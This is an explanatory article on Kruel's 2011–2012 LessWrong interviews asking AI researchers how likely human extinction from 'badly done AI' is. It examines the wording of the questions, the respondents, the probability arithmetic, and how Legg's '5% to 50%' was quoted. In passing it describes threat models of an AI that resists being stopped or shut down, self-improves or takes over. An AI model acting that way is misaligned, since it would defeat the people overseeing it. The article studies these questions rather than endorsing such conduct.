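# The 2011–2012 LessWrong interviews asking AI researchers for the probability of human extinction

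## Who ran the interviews and who was asked

In June 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu, began emailing artificial intelligence researchers a short list of questions and posting their replies on the internet forum LessWrong. By 2013 he had published replies from 36 people, including Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. One question was about the probability that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, and the answers ranged from zero to 95 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, replied "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," which people still quote.

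Other people were also polling experts at the time. LessWrong's wiki page on the interviews points to two surveys from 2011, one by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, the other by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Both teams questioned people at specialist conferences, who already took humanlike machines seriously. Kruel's series was loose, but it is worth reading mainly because he also wrote to people who had shown no interest in the subject.

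### The setting in 2011

LessWrong is a forum about how to reason well. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute worried mainly about an AI that could rewrite its own program. Such a machine might soon become far more capable than people. If its makers had got its goals slightly wrong, it might pursue those goals at humanity's expense, even without malice.

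The mathematician John Baez was one of the few established scientists who had engaged with this in public. On 24 May, eighteen days before Kruel's first post, he published the last part of a long interview with Yudkowsky in *This Week's Finds (Week 313)* (Baez, 2011). Kruel asked Baez to review Yudkowsky's arguments and say whether he rejected them, failed to understand them or accepted them. Kruel added that he did not yet have the education to review them himself.

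Even the institute's friends doubted that publicity was its job. In a conversation that the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) documented, Holden Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, whether the institute should raise awareness of the problem or develop tools to address it, and Tallinn preferred tools. This left room for a volunteer to raise awareness by email.

The biggest AI news of 2011 was Watson, an IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February. When Kruel asked Nilsson about human-level machines, Nilsson listed what computers already did better than people: calculus, chess, many planning and scheduling tasks, *Jeopardy!*, and probably the work of many translators. Each of these tasks had its own program. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was still one approach among several. It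 became the dominant approach only after a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in the autumn of 2012.

Daniel Burfoot, a reader who worked in AI, commented on XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011) that a program that could produce pictures of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people would be a huge milestone. He thought the goal "impossibly distant", but image generators reached it in about a decade.

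### Kruel and his reasons

Kruel was a layman who told the people he wrote to that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic ties. IIIM's *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from an Icelandic AI institute, describes him as a "self-proclaimed transhumanist and skeptic". A transhumanist is someone who wants people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. Kruel was a regular on LessWrong. He had given the Singularity Institute money more than once and thought its work important, but he found some of its central arguments unconvincing and often said so.

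He once explained this by saying he treated AI risk as he treated climate change. He could not check the calculations, so he sided with the experts while giving some weight to the dissenters, an approach that only works if somebody finds out what the experts think.

The first interview, *Q&A with Stan Franklin on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), opens by saying that Kruel wanted to "raise and estimate" academic awareness of the risks. These aims conflict, because a pollster tries not to change the opinions he measures. Kruel hoped that a researcher who had heard of the danger might "think twice" on noticing something dramatic in the lab, and might mention it to students and colleagues. In the comments under the Franklin interview, he said he was asking in order to make people think about the risks without implying that they were wrong. He added that he was well placed to do this because anyone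 embarrassed by the emails could truthfully say that Kruel had no connection with the institute, was critical of LessWrong and did not understand the important arguments. Another reader replied that it still looked "a bit sneaky", now that Kruel had admitted it in public.

He had some contact with the institute. He said its staff knew what his emails looked like, and that he asked them for help when he had to answer a researcher's reply.

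Carl Shulman, who did research on AI risk, warned in a comment on Kruel's interview with Schmidhuber that a short unsolicited email was a poor way to introduce a busy scientist to the idea. He thought it might sour people on more careful treatments, such as the academic book Bostrom was then writing, published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Kruel reported a little evidence on each side. One professor had told him that the subject was important and that he would now research it. But one recipient who had seen how LessWrong's commenters treated the published answers wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Another joked that he might now keep his answers to himself.

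The quarrel also reached the LessWrong wiki, where a critic called the series "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out" in a version of *Interview series on risks from AI* preserved in the page's edit history. On the discussion page, *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel answered that he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times.

### From email to post

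The series began with a letter to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Kruel posted a draft and asked readers to improve it. In *Help writing Marvin Minsky*, one reader called a question both vague and leading, and another thought the tone "somewhat excessively groveling". A reader also suggested asking how aware researchers were of the risks "relative to the ideal level".

Kruel asked for help at 12:45 p.m. on 10 June and posted Franklin's answers at 3:22 p.m. the next day, according to the timestamps on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. By then Franklin had answered a question about awareness "relative to the ideal level". Minsky never replied to Kruel.

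The email that Kruel settled on, which LessWrong preserves in full, had the subject line "Questions regarding possible risks from artificial intelligence". He addressed the recipient as a "noted expert" and said he wanted to learn about the academic perception of artificial general intelligence. He asked for answers and permission to publish them, explained that this was an informal interview for a community blog, and offered to send reading material on request. The email then listed the people who had already taken part, followed by the questions, whose wording changed as the series went on.

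Interviewees were offered reading material but did not have to read it, so they answered from what they already knew. Peter Gacs, a theorist of computation, had glanced at LessWrong and guessed that the questions were influenced by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose books he had not read. Franklin gave his permission on condition that Kruel warn readers that the answers were "strictly half-baked and off-the-top-of-my-head" and might change radically if he thought about the matter further. One commenter concluded that the disclaimer destroyed any information in Franklin's other answers. That goes too far, since a professor's first reaction is some evidence of the ideas circulating at the time, but the disclaimer is a fair warning against treating exact figures as precise.

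Kruel published the replies more or less as he received them. He said he had corrected about two typos, and only when he felt sure of them. After publication, he invited each person to check the text and send changes. One of his corrections introduced an error by changing John Tromp's "Its importance grows" to "It's importance growth".

Kruel said, when asked, that he had no well-defined method for choosing people. He wrote to famous researchers, by which he meant well cited or well regarded, and to everyone he found listed on Wikipedia. He also searched the web for terms such as "reinforcement learning" and wrote to the people who turned up. He contacted people who had written papers, people they linked to on their own sites, and anyone LessWrong readers suggested. At one point he spoke of "many hundreds" of recipients.

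Kruel found some participants through comments. One commenter said he was "afraid of" Abram Demski, a doctoral student who wrote brilliant comments on LessWrong and had done paid work on a self-improving AI. Kruel asked the commenter who else he was afraid of, and interviewed Demski. The reader Burfoot was invited in the comment thread and answered there. He put the chance of extinction from badly done AI at 40 percent, but he is not in the official list of interviews.

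To guard against the charge of cherry-picking, Kruel posted every answer he received, as long as its author allowed it. Readers could also nominate anyone they thought he had overlooked. Posting every permitted answer kept him from hiding inconvenient replies, but it couldn't correct for who chose to reply, and a fair number of people declined.

### Who answered

Kruel published answers from 28 people in ten LessWrong posts. The first six posts in the table are interviews with one person each, and the last four are group posts with several people's answers side by side.

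| Date | Respondents | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2011 | Stan Franklin | Computer scientist, University of Memphis |
| 15 June 2011 | Jürgen Schmidhuber | Computer scientist at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory |
| 17 June 2011 | Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind |
| December 2011 | Richard Carrier | Historian and philosopher |
| 19 December 2011 | Michael Littman | Researcher in reinforcement learning |
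| January 2012 | Abram Demski | Doctoral student, University of Southern California |
| January 2012 | Brandon Rohrer, Tim Finin, Pat Hayes | A roboticist and two AI researchers |
| January 2012 | Nils Nilsson, Peter Bentley, David Plaisted, Hector Levesque | Computer scientists, all but Bentley from older, logic-based AI |
| January 2012 | Paul Cohen, Alan Bundy, Pei Wang, J. Storrs Hall, William Uther | AI researchers, two of them (Wang and Hall) known for work on general AI |
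| January 2012 | Michael Dyer, John Tromp, Kevin Korb, Leo Pape, Peter Gacs, Donald Loveland, Eray Ozkural, Laurent Orseau, Richard Loosemore, Monica Anderson | Mixed: professors, a postdoc, an unfinished PhD, a startup founder |

The people on either side of the gap between June and December did not all receive the same questions, which matters when comparing their answers. All of these posts predate the ImageNet result.

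Six more posts, with eight people, appeared only on Kruel's own site. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) gathers the ten LessWrong posts into one sequence and lists the other six separately. One of the six paired John Laird with Kristinn Thórisson, who both build general AI systems. The wiki's edit history shows the order in which the other five posts joined the list: the statistician Larry Wasserman, then Randal Koene and Alexey Potapov together, then the cognitive scientist Mark Changizi, then Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, and then Gowers.

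Many of the people interviewed were AI researchers, but some came from other fields, so the common description of the interviews as a survey of AI researchers is only partly accurate. Nilsson, Bundy, Levesque and Hayes had spent decades in AI. Carrier is a historian, Gowers a mathematician and Wasserman a statistician. Tromp's recent research was on counting the legal positions in the board game Go. Anderson ran her own company, and Hall was an independent scientist. Others, including Legg, Schmidhuber, Wang and Orseau, were trying to build general machine intelligence at a time when most of their colleagues were not. Franklin, who was also in this group, told XiXiDu that the movement was healthy and growing but "still marginal" within AI. An average over all 36 people would depend on the mix of these groups, which nobody chose deliberately.

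### The terms in the questions

Several terms recur in the emails. *Human-level AI* means a machine about as capable as people across many kinds of mental work, though several respondents denied that the phrase has a clear meaning. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can learn and reason across many domains, unlike Watson or a chess program, which does one job. *Self-modification* means that an AI changes its own program, possibly in ways that make it more capable. An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential; Kruel used the term for events on the scale of extinction.

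*Provably friendly* and *provably non-dangerous* mean that there is a formal proof, as in mathematics, that an AI will act in line with human values or will do no harm. Kruel defined *badly done AI* as an AGI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of the phrase, because it includes a carefully built, well-tested system if its makers had no such proof.

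Later versions of the email also used a piece of notation, P(human extinction | badly done AI). The vertical bar means "given that", and the whole expression is a *conditional probability*: the chance of the first thing on the assumption that the second is true. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways for the century to go. In 20 of them somebody builds a badly done AI, and in 2 of those 20 it kills everyone. The conditional probability of extinction is then 2 out of 20, or 10 percent. The overall probability of extinction by this route is 2 out of 100, or 2 percent. In general,

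P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which here is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10.

Kruel's notation means the 10 percent, a probability that assumes such a machine exists. Somebody who thinks the machine very unlikely could therefore still answer with a high number. For somebody who gives the machine no chance at all, the formula divides by zero and yields no answer.

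## What the extinction question asked

Kruel changed the extinction question at least four times between June 2011 and January 2012, so two answers of "one percent" from different months may be estimates of different things.

| Date | Who answered | Event | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 15 June 2011 | Franklin, Schmidhuber | "Us being wiped out" by badly done AI | None stated | None |
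| 17 June 2011 | Legg | "Negative" consequences (extinction) and "extremely negative" ones (suffering) | Badly done AI, undefined | None |
| December 2011 and January 2012 | Carrier, Littman, Rohrer, Finin, Hayes, Nilsson, Bentley, Plaisted, Levesque, Uther, Pape, Loveland | Human extinction | Badly done AI, usually defined as self-modifying AGI that is not provably non-dangerous | None |
| January 2012 | Wang, Hall, Cohen | Human extinction by AI | Somebody creates a self-modifying AI that is not provably non-dangerous | None |
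| January 2012, final version | Korb, Tromp, Dyer, Gacs, Ozkural, Orseau, Loosemore, Anderson | Human extinction by AI | The same | 100 years |

Legg's version of the question was the oddest. It classed extinction as "negative" rather than "extremely negative" because Kruel ranked suffering as worse. Legg received a remark defining these terms, so his answer of "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" does concern extinction. Without the remark, a reader would probably have thought of lost jobs or crashed cars. Kruel dropped suffering from the later versions.

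### Cause and condition

From December, most people were asked for the probability "of human extinction as a result of badly done AI", with an explanatory remark that restated this as P(human extinction | badly done AI), which is a different quantity. In the earlier example of 100 equally likely ways for the century to go, the quoted wording most naturally means the 2 percent and the formula means the 10 percent.

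The formula also leaves out the cause of extinction. Taken literally, it covers an asteroid that kills everyone in a world that happens to contain a badly done AI. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman corrected both faults by assuming Kruel meant extinction *caused by* badly done AI, given badly done AI. He answered "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a very small quantity. Few others said which reading they had chosen. David Plaisted replied that people would worry enough about intelligent computers to take safeguards, which could mean either that nobody will build a dangerous machine or that a dangerous machine will do little harm.

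By the middle of January, Kruel had changed the question in much the same way as Littman, specifying extinction "by AI" and making it conditional on somebody creating the machine. The new wording still didn't define what counts as extinction *by* AI. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, William Uther called the question poorly specified because most researchers build AI as a tool, and it is unclear where the blame lies when a tool does harm. He brought up the American argument over whether guns kill people or people do. Hall, in the same group of interviews, found extinction "unlikely but not inconceivable" and thought that if it happened, the AI would be part of a military doomsday device, though someone else might well attribute those deaths to war.

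Pei Wang objected to the word "probability" and gave no number. He said the word made little sense here unless one dropped all of its mathematical meaning.

### "Provably"

The definition of badly done AI depends on the word "provably", which irritated many respondents. Most of them complained in reply to a separate question, on whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI. Franklin told XiXiDu, "Proofs occur only in mathematics." Leo Pape, a postdoc in Schmidhuber's group, said much the same, and added that air travel would be a lot safer if anyone could prove how even simple machines would behave. Littman pointed out that people aren't provably friendly to us either, even though we have been negotiating with them for thousands of years.

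Laurent Orseau, who worked on the theory of general AI, wrote that only a dead AI is provably friendly, and that the same is true of humans. He suggested the weaker goal of a "provably epsilon-friendly" AI, one proven to have only a tiny chance of ever being unfriendly, but he wasn't sure that this was possible either.

Wang asked what would have happened if somebody had told the Wright brothers to prove the airplane safe before building one. He also argued that an AI that learns will behave according to its experience as well as its design, so a proof about the design cannot show how it will behave later. Hall compared demanding a proof of safety to requiring proof, from a baby's DNA, that the child will never sin. He wanted ordinary testing and quality assurance instead.

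These objections are strong against a proof that a machine will be good for the world, since nobody can write "good for the world" as a theorem, but weaker against more modest proofs. Under the Franklin interview, one commenter listed properties that a programmer might really prove: that the AI has no security holes of certain kinds, that it survives single-bit errors, and that it finds the right answer in test cases much simpler than the world. Another, Kaj Sotala, had understood "friendliness proofs" to mean proofs that an AI will keep its original goal however often it improves itself. That is a clear thing to try to prove, but it would not make an AI non-dangerous in Kruel's sense, because the original goal could be terrible.

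If Franklin and Pape are right, every self-modifying AGI is "badly done", however careful its makers, so the extinction question's condition is met if anybody builds one. Richard Loosemore, a lecturer who worked on AGI, thought instead that people would never manage to make designs with unprovable motives intelligent enough to be dangerous. In his view, the condition described a machine that could not exist, so he called the question "loaded" and rejected its premises.

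In 2012, Kruel added "if that is even possible" after "not provably non-dangerous". When a reader said they didn't know what he meant by "provably friendly" and that researchers wouldn't either, he replied, "That doesn't matter too much." He was interested in how people interpreted the phrase, and he thought it more important that they encountered the idea at all. He then rewrote the friendliness question to ask how important it is to research the risks, but he kept "provably" in the extinction question.

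### "Human-level"

The extinction question never contained the phrase "human-level", though it came between two questions that did. The first was about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, and the second was about how fast such a machine could improve itself.

Hayes refused to name a date because he thought intelligence, unlike sea level, can't be measured on a single scale. He said machines were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman, or just non-human, in others. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called talk of human-level intelligence "largely meaningless" and said that in one sense all life on Earth has it, having evolved for the same length of time. Uther also denied that intelligence has one dimension. He wrote that computers could beat the best people at chess, but no robot could tidy a child's messy bedroom.

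Nilsson had the same doubt, so he substituted his own question, about when AI could do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. This was more useful than a refusal, and some readers took it as a model. One reader suggested that Kruel define the phrase by activities such as programming, engineering and research. Kruel's next version asked about AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming".

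Another reader noticed that "roughly as good" still seemed to require a machine that matched people at everything at once. Kruel agreed and added "(or better, perhaps unevenly)", so that the description set a minimum level of ability. Both wordings are preserved on LessWrong.

Dropping "human-level" improved the answers somewhat, though one commenter thought it had improved them a lot. Wang and Hall both gave dates, but Paul Cohen, who directed a school of information science at the University of Arizona, still didn't name a year. Wang also explained that by "roughly as good as humans" he meant an AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people but doesn't necessarily have the same abilities, which is not what Kruel had written.

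The same round of changes replaced "AGI" with "AI" in the extinction question. Taken literally, the new condition covers even a weak program that edits its own code. Most respondents were probably thinking of something more capable, since the previous question was about AI that is good at general reasoning.

### The missing deadline

Kruel set no time limit for most of the series, so people chose their own. Schmidhuber described the chance of AI wiping us out as "Low for the next few months." Nilsson gave 0.01 percent for the current century and wrote, "Beyond that, who knows?" Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, answered "Ultimately 95%". Loveland also wrote that he felt people were safe from an AI takeover this century, so he and Nilsson may hardly have disagreed about that period, despite their very different numbers.

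Kevin Korb, who taught Bayesian reasoning at Monash University in Australia, put the objection most bluntly. He told Kruel that the question was poorly phrased and needed a time frame, because "the probability of human extinction sometime or other is 1". That is true of extinction from all causes, but not necessarily of extinction by AI, since something else could kill everyone first. Korb was right, though, that an answer without a time frame is hard to compare with anything, and Kruel added "within 100 years" to the question.

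He added the limit to the published question after Korb had replied, and said so in a note. There is no such note for the other seven people who answered that version of the question.

The final wording, which LessWrong lists as the current one, also leaves it unclear whether the 100 years begin on the date of the email or at the creation of the AI. Korb's forecasts show how much this matters. He gave a 10 percent chance of AI as good as people at science and engineering by 2050, and a 50 percent chance by 2200. A straight line between those dates gives about 27 percent by 2112. If such an AI were certain to come eventually and to kill everyone on arrival, the probability of extinction within 100 years would be about 27 percent counting from 2012 and 100 percent counting from the AI's creation.

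### Richard Carrier's answer

Carrier, the historian and philosopher, analyzed the question more thoroughly than anyone else in the series. He supported the Singularity Institute's work and thought AI developers should support it too. He also gave some of the smallest probabilities that Kruel received.

He first set aside the kind of extinction he considered likely, in which people voluntarily turn themselves into something else, which he called *Homo cyberneticus*. He put the probability of this at 90 percent or more if any AGI were developed, with an even chance of it happening by the year 3000.

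That left involuntary extinction, and here he said that everything depended on the meaning of "badly done". He distinguished two types:

- Type (a) has more power than its makers think they gave it, and causes trouble.
- Type (b) has so much more power than they think that it can prevent people from taking that power away.

Carrier thought AI that people could still stop, type (a), was probably inevitable and would probably kill some people. He compared it to the *Titanic* and Three Mile Island, failures that people survived and learned from. He considered unstoppable AI, type (b), very improbable, because AI depends on power grids and servers that people can shut down, smash or bomb. He thought an AI that tried to build its own infrastructure would be too slow and too obvious to succeed. He expected people to be well on the way to becoming machines themselves by the time machines had their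 own factories and power supplies.

He then put the probability of involuntary extinction below 10^-20 if the AI is stoppable, and between 0.33 and 0.67 if it is unstoppable. He also put the probability of getting an unstoppable AI below 10^-20.

Carrier didn't combine the figures, but anyone can:

P(extinction | badly done AI) = P(extinction | stoppable) × P(stoppable) + P(extinction | unstoppable) × P(unstoppable)

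If nearly all badly done AI is stoppable, the total is at most 10^-20 × 1 + 0.67 × 10^-20, or about 1.7 × 10^-20.

The first half of that sum is tiny almost by definition, because Carrier put every AI that people cannot stop into type (b). People can stop any AI left in type (a), so it would hardly ever kill everyone. A LessWrong commenter suspected "fancy footwork based on definitions" and pointed out that if (a) means that humans win, the chance that humans lose given (a) may indeed be very small. All the real danger is in type (b), where Carrier himself thought extinction about as likely as not. His total is small only because he thought type (b) would almost never occur.

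An argument about power grids and servers cannot justify a probability as low as 10^-20. Suppose Carrier were 99.9 percent sure of that argument and believed that, if it was wrong, one badly done AI in 100 would be unstoppable. The chance of an unstoppable AI would be at least 1 in 100,000, and the chance of extinction at least 3 in a million, about 200 trillion times his total. Someone who accepted both of his conditional figures but put the chance of an unstoppable AI at 10 percent would get an extinction risk of roughly 3 to 7 percent.

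His small figures are for involuntary extinction "without replacement". Read literally, his categories therefore omit a machine that kills everyone and takes their place, even though he had described that case a few lines earlier. He probably meant replacement by humanity's own descendants.

Carrier was more careful about deadlines than Korb expected people to be. He said his estimate covered unlimited time, because an AI that doesn't attack at its first opportunity becomes rapidly less likely to attack in each later year. The total risk can then stay small over any length of time. If it is 1 percent in the first year and the yearly risk halves after that, the total never reaches 2 percent.

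He thought AI was a negligible threat to human survival, but he regarded smaller AI disasters as practically certain. He called awareness of the risks "very low", even among AI developers, and wanted Apple to employ an expert with real power to impose safeguards on its voice assistant Siri, at a cost of no more than $250,000 a year.

### The quarrel over the wording

LessWrong readers argued about the questions for as long as Kruel kept sending them. Under the interview with Nilsson, one commenter, who shared Shulman's worry, advised Kruel to condense the extinction question and three others into something "less loaded". Another complained that the questions made Kruel look like a crank. A third found some of them "cringe-inducing" but was glad to have the answers, several of which seemed insightful and well argued.

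The attack on the wiki page came from a user named Grognor. His explanation for the edit, preserved on LessWrong, contains so many negatives that its literal meaning is that Kruel failed to avoid good questions. He evidently meant that the wording invited "maximum disdain" for the subject. Kruel reversed the edit and noted that readers could suggest improvements at any time.

On the discussion page, which LessWrong reproduces, he added that he hadn't agreed with every suggestion but that the questions were "both neutral and to the point". He had taken care with them, and the replacement for "human-level" came largely from his readers. But "neutral" is harder to defend, because anyone who thinks such proofs are impossible has to call every self-modifying AGI "badly done" before giving a number.

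One reader proposed a more thorough fix, in which Kruel would present the strange scenarios openly as hypotheticals and ask how likely each one's assumptions were and what would follow if they held. Kruel objected to using hypotheticals. If he told people to suppose that a dangerous AI was possible and then asked how important it was to make it safe, he said, they might as well reply, "How important is your life to you?" That was a fair complaint about the friendliness question, but it doesn't apply to asking for two probabilities. Kruel never split the extinction question in this way, so nobody had to say how likely it was that anyone would build a badly done AI. Carrier volunteered a figure for his unstoppable type, so others can check his arithmetic.

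## Shane Legg's answer of 5 to 50 percent

Shane Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" became the best-known reply in the series, even though he answered in a few lines and almost nobody quotes Carrier, who explained his assumptions at length. Legg was guessing at the probability of human extinction within a year of somebody building human-level AI, and he immediately added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Few later quotations include both the one-year period and the caveat.

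### Legg in 2011

Legg is a New Zealander who worked as a programmer before he became an AI researcher. According to a September 2023 TIME profile, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* during that time, made his own forecast of human-level AI, and took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory.

His supervisor there was Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI weights every computable explanation of its observations, giving more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it gave theorists a precise model to study. Legg finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, and it won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute.

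In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, whom he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman. Kruel's introduction to the interview mentioned Legg's thesis, prize and work with Hutter, but not DeepMind. Few readers would have recognized the name. When Google bought the company in January 2014, for a reported $400 million, TechRadar's *Google buys AI start-up DeepMind* still described it as "little-known".

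Legg already knew the Singularity Institute's arguments well. He shared its worry but disagreed with its strategy, which was unusual among the people Kruel wrote to. In a blog post from before DeepMind, he wrote that the institute seemed to trust only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought that relying on this single approach meant "almost certain failure", and suggested that the institute act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising AGI teams and dropping those that made no progress.

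### What he told Kruel

Legg said the probability of human extinction "depends a lot on how you define things." He thought that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part. But he saw a big difference between extinction "within a year of something like human level AI" and extinction within a million years. His estimate of 5 to 50 percent was for extinction within the year.

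Legg gave no figure for extinction within any period between one year and a million years. If an AI took five years to kill everyone, that would count toward his "eventually" but not toward his range. His estimate of the total risk from AI would therefore have to be at least as high as the range.

A year is also short, so the high end of the range requires events to move fast. Legg did not claim to know they would. Asked about self-improvement, he said he expected the people who built a human-level machine to scale it up well beyond human ability, after which it would probably start improving itself. He said this self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each increase in computing power.

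Suppose s is the chance that a machine becomes able to kill everyone within a year of reaching human level, and k is the chance that it then does so in that year. The chance of extinction in the first year is s × k. For this to reach 50 percent, s and k must each be at least 50 percent, and if one is exactly 50 percent, the other must be 100. It reaches 5 percent if both are about 22 percent. Legg didn't give values for s or k, but someone who doesn't know whether rapid self-improvement is possible will find 5 percent much easier to reach than 50.

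Legg thought prolonged suffering "quite unlikely". He wrote that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently", and he didn't expect anyone to design a machine to maximize human suffering. Neither reason applies to a machine that keeps people alive for some purpose of its own and is indifferent to how they feel.

One commenter on the interview liked Legg's answers but thought he was wrong about extinction. The commenter argued that most intelligent agents would value history and that humans had set off a major transition in evolution, so "no sane agent would throw that away". Another reader asked whether humanity would count as surviving if an AI merely stored information about people and could simulate them. The first commenter expected some living humans to remain as well, though as a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem. This is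 an argument against literal extinction, but it offers little comfort. It also depends on the AI finding living people more useful than good records of them, which the commenter gave little reason to expect.

Kruel also asked which existential risk was most likely to do the greatest harm to Legg's long-term goals if nobody did anything about it. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and an engineered pathogen "a close second", although he admitted that he knew little about pathogens. In this answer he ranked the risks without estimating their size. Someone who put AI at 2 percent and pathogens at 1.9 percent would rank them the same way as someone who put them at 40 and 38 percent.

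Legg said the problem needed "much more" money than it was getting, but that money alone was unlikely to help much and might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural. He wrote that the serious study of the risks of human-level AI would "remain fringe" until people took seriously the idea that it could arrive within their lifetimes.

Legg told Kruel that awareness of AI risk was "too low", but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Kruel was emailing researchers partly to raise awareness, and Legg was one of the few who pointed out that raising it could be dangerous.

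Franklin and Pape had doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly before building it. Legg had a different objection, calling it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it (he had proposed a measure himself), let alone on how a human-level AI would work. He asked how anyone could make a thing safe without knowing what it was. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

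One commenter replied that understanding AGI is separate from building it, since researchers could study a class of designs, check that the class was safe, and only then explore within it. The commenter was right that Legg's argument doesn't show that anyone has to build AGI first. But AI researchers have learned much of what they know about neural networks by training them and seeing what they do, which is closer to what Legg had in mind.

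### Three readings of the range

Legg's sentence leaves some doubt about what the 5 to 50 percent is a percentage of. There are three possibilities:

- the chance of extinction if somebody builds human-level AI;
- the chance of extinction if somebody builds human-level AI and does it badly;
- the chance of extinction overall, including the possibility that nobody builds such an AI.

Kruel had also asked when human-level AI would arrive, and Legg gave a 90 percent chance of it by 2050. That makes it possible to turn the conditional readings into overall probabilities. If the range is conditional on human-level AI alone, then

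P(extinction) = P(human-level AI by 2050) × P(extinction | human-level AI),

which is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 at the low end and 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 at the high end.

If the range applies only to badly done AI, the calculation also requires the share of human-level AI that is badly done, which Legg did not give. The table uses one-half as an illustration and assumes that well-made AI never kills everyone.

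| What the 5 to 50 percent assumes | Calculation | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 0.9 × (5% to 50%) | 4.5% to 45% |
| Badly done human-level AI | 0.9 × 0.5 × (5% to 50%) | 2.25% to 22.5% |
| Nothing | None needed | 5% to 50% |

These figures cover only AI that arrives by 2050 and only extinction within a year of its arrival. They also rest on the assumption, from Kruel's question about dates, that no global catastrophe would halt progress first.

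Legg's words fit the first row best, because he chose the condition "within a year of something like human level AI" himself. The second row also has some support, because Kruel had asked about badly done AI and Legg may have assumed that condition without repeating it. The third row is how most people would read the bare figure, but it is the hardest to defend because Legg's condition assumes that human-level AI has been built.

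The choice between the first and third rows hardly matters, because they differ by a tenth, while the top of Legg's range is ten times the bottom. The second row could matter much more, because it depends on the share of human-level AIs that are badly done. If that share were only one in ten, the result would be 0.45 to 4.5 percent. If Franklin and Pape were right that nobody can prove an AI safe, every human-level AI would be badly done by Kruel's later definition, and the result would again be 4.5 to 45 percent. But Legg answered before Kruel had defined "badly done", and he may have taken it to mean something closer to "disastrous", in which case 5 percent would be surprisingly low.

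Legg's answer, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," means that either figure would seem reasonable to him. The range is not a confidence interval, which a statistician calculates from data by a method that captures the true value in a known share of cases, usually 95 percent. Legg had no data on human-level AI and didn't say how likely the true value was to lie between his two numbers.

There is no correct midpoint between Legg's 5 and 50 percent, so anyone who reports a single number for him has chosen a way to average the two. The arithmetic mean is 27.5 percent. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is about 16 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds (1 to 19 for 5 percent and 1 to 1 for 50 percent) gives about 19 percent.

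Legg's answer still gives some information. His lower figure, 1 in 20, is far above Littman's "epsilon" or Nilsson's 0.01 percent, and his upper figure is well short of certainty. But he didn't give a reason for stopping at 5 percent rather than 0.5, and if nobody has a good estimate of the probability, nobody can reliably estimate its lower limit either. More careful forecasters have the same problem. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an Axios explainer published fifteen years after the interview, told readers that there was no scientific way to determine the odds.

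### How the quotation travelled

The general press picked up the interview when Google bought DeepMind, because reporters wanted to know who the founders were and Legg had said something alarming on the record. Their articles mostly left out his probability estimates.

Bianca Bosker's *Huffington Post* article survives as a copy on the blog Documenting the Coming Singularity, titled *An Ethics Board Could Be Humanity's Salvation* (2014). She called Legg's words an "ominous prediction" "more befitting a ranting survivalist than an award-winning computer scientist". She opened with his remark that human extinction would probably occur eventually, then moved to AI as his "number 1 risk for this century". NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, a summary for a New Zealand audience, repeats these two quotations in the same order but omits the range, the one-year condition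 and the admission of ignorance.

Each quotation is accurate, but together they are misleading. Legg said "probably" about extinction at any time in the future, with some kind of technology playing a part. He said "this century" in reply to a different question, which asked him to rank risks. A reader who sees the two quotations together could easily conclude that he expected AI to wipe out humanity by 2100. Neither remark implies that, and his actual estimate was left out.

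*The Economist* slightly overstated Legg's answer. Its article *Machine learning*, which survives in a repost, reported that Legg had "predicted" that AI "running amok", in the magazine's phrase, would be the century's biggest existential risk to humans. The article left out that Legg ranked pathogens a close second, and that Kruel's question assumed nobody did anything to reduce the risk. A blog connected to *The New York Times* understated the answer, reporting only that Legg thought technology and AI could have negative consequences for humanity, without the interview's definition of "negative consequences" as extinction.

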